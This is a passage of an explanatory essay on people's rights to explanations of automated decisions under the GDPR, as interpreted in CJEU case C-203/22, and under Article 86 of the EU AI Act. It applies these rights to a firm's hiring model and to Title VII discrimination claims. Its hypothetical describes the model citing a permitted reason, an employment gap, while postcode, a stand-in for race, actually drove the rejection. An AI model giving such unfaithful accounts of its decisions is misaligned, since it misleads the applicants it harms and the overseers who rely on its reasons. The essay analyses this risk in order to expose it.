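The GDPR, the EU's main data protection law, gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic behind certain fully automated decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, interpreted this right in February 2025 in case C-203/22. According to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), an Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract after the company Dun & Bradstreet assessed her credit automatically. The Court held that the explanation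 must enable her to understand and challenge the decision.

The European Court of Justice requires more than a plausible reason. datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring* quotes its requirement that the company explain "the procedure and principles actually applied". The company had apparently given the customer a different result from the one it had used, and Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* reports that it must explain how it reached the result it used. Giving the customer the formula is not enough, because few people could understand it. The Court suggested that telling her how far a change in her data would have changed the result might be enough. The hiring firm could provide something similar by rerunning edited applications.

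This right concerns decisions that a machine makes without meaningful human involvement, so it may not cover job applicants rejected by a recruiter who really reviewed the model's advice. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR's rules on automated decisions.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act creates another right, which does not require the decision to be fully automated. It covers decisions that rely on certain high-risk AI systems and significantly affect someone in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights (Prighter, *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)*). She can ask for a clear account of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The consumer federation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the account must let people challenge the decision effectively. The wording of Article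 86 leaves open whether a "main element" has to be a cause of the decision or can be a reason that supports it, though an account of the system's role that left out a decisive postcode would be hard to call clear. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it (Springlex, *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making*).

It is unclear whether a job applicant can use Article 86 yet. Holistic AI's *Article 113* gives 2 August 2026 as the general starting date for the AI Act, and Article 86 is not among the exceptions. But Article 86 depends on a system being high-risk. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a set of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed most of the rules for classifying systems as high-risk until 2 December 2027 in areas that include employment. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force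 today* (2026) adds that not every AI system in these areas counts as high-risk.

Under the amended Act, the rules cover high-risk systems already in service before the relevant date only if their design changes significantly afterwards, with a separate deadline of August 2030 for systems meant for public authorities. Read literally, this limit would also apply to the right to an explanation, so a private firm that doesn't significantly change its older screening system might never owe an applicant an explanation under Article 86.

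### Matching the standard to the use

These laws do not always demand the real reason. They demand it where a person needs it to prove discrimination, correct an error or hold an institution to account. A firm can match its own checks to its purposes in a similar way:

| Purpose | Valid? | Faithful? | Complete? | Helps predict other decisions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settling one allocation | Yes | Not if the policy dictates the result | No | No |
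| Hearing an appeal | Yes | Yes, if the model will decide again | Where an omitted factor could change the result | No |
| Deciding a discrimination claim | Not sufficient | Yes | Yes, for the forbidden factor | Useful as evidence |
| Continuing to use the system | Yes, across many cases | Yes | Yes, for factors that matter | Yes |

If the policy requires the firm to reject the applicant, a valid explanation is enough to show that she should not get an interview. If the policy only permits a rejection, the firm also has to explain why it rejected her rather than somebody else. Similarly, a true account of Tom's health does not explain why 56 people are ahead of him in the queue. The explanation has to compare him with them under the same criteria.

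A human reviewer who decides an appeal afresh under the policy can concentrate on whether the stated reason is valid. The reviewer needs the facts and that reason, and can correct the result if the reason fails. But some firms might handle an appeal by correcting the record and running the model again. Suppose the model cited a gap in an applicant's employment, but her postcode was what influenced the decision. If she proves that the gap was parental leave, the model may reject her again, citing another permitted reason. This kind of appeal is useful to her only if the stated reason was a real one.

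The firm's tests of 200 rejections show why the real reasons matter in a discrimination claim. Postcodes are not a protected characteristic in American employment law, but suppose the evidence showed that the model used them as a stand-in for race. Changing the postcode alone turned 50 rejections into invitations, so those applicants can argue that they would have had an interview if race had not counted. For another 25, the gap and the postcode were each enough to cause a rejection. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, these applicants may still win if race was a motivating factor. If the firm proves that it would have rejected them anyway for the valid reason, the discrimination is still unlawful, but a court cannot award them damages or order the firm to hire them.

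A firm should not treat the result of one postcode edit as conclusive either way. Lazar warns that models can infer race from many other details, so an application with a new postcode may still indicate the applicant's race through their school or previous jobs. American law also recognises claims that a practice disproportionately harms a protected group without adequate justification, and these claims do not require proof of discriminatory motive.

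**Continuing to use the system.** The firm's decision now affects future applicants. Suppose it drops the gap clause next month and tells the model. If the model was rejecting people for their gaps, it should start inviting them, but if it was rejecting them for their postcodes, it may keep doing so and cite a different clause. Every explanation could be valid both before and after the change. The firm should therefore rerun a sample of applications under the new policy, varying the gaps and postcodes, before it lets the model screen anyone.
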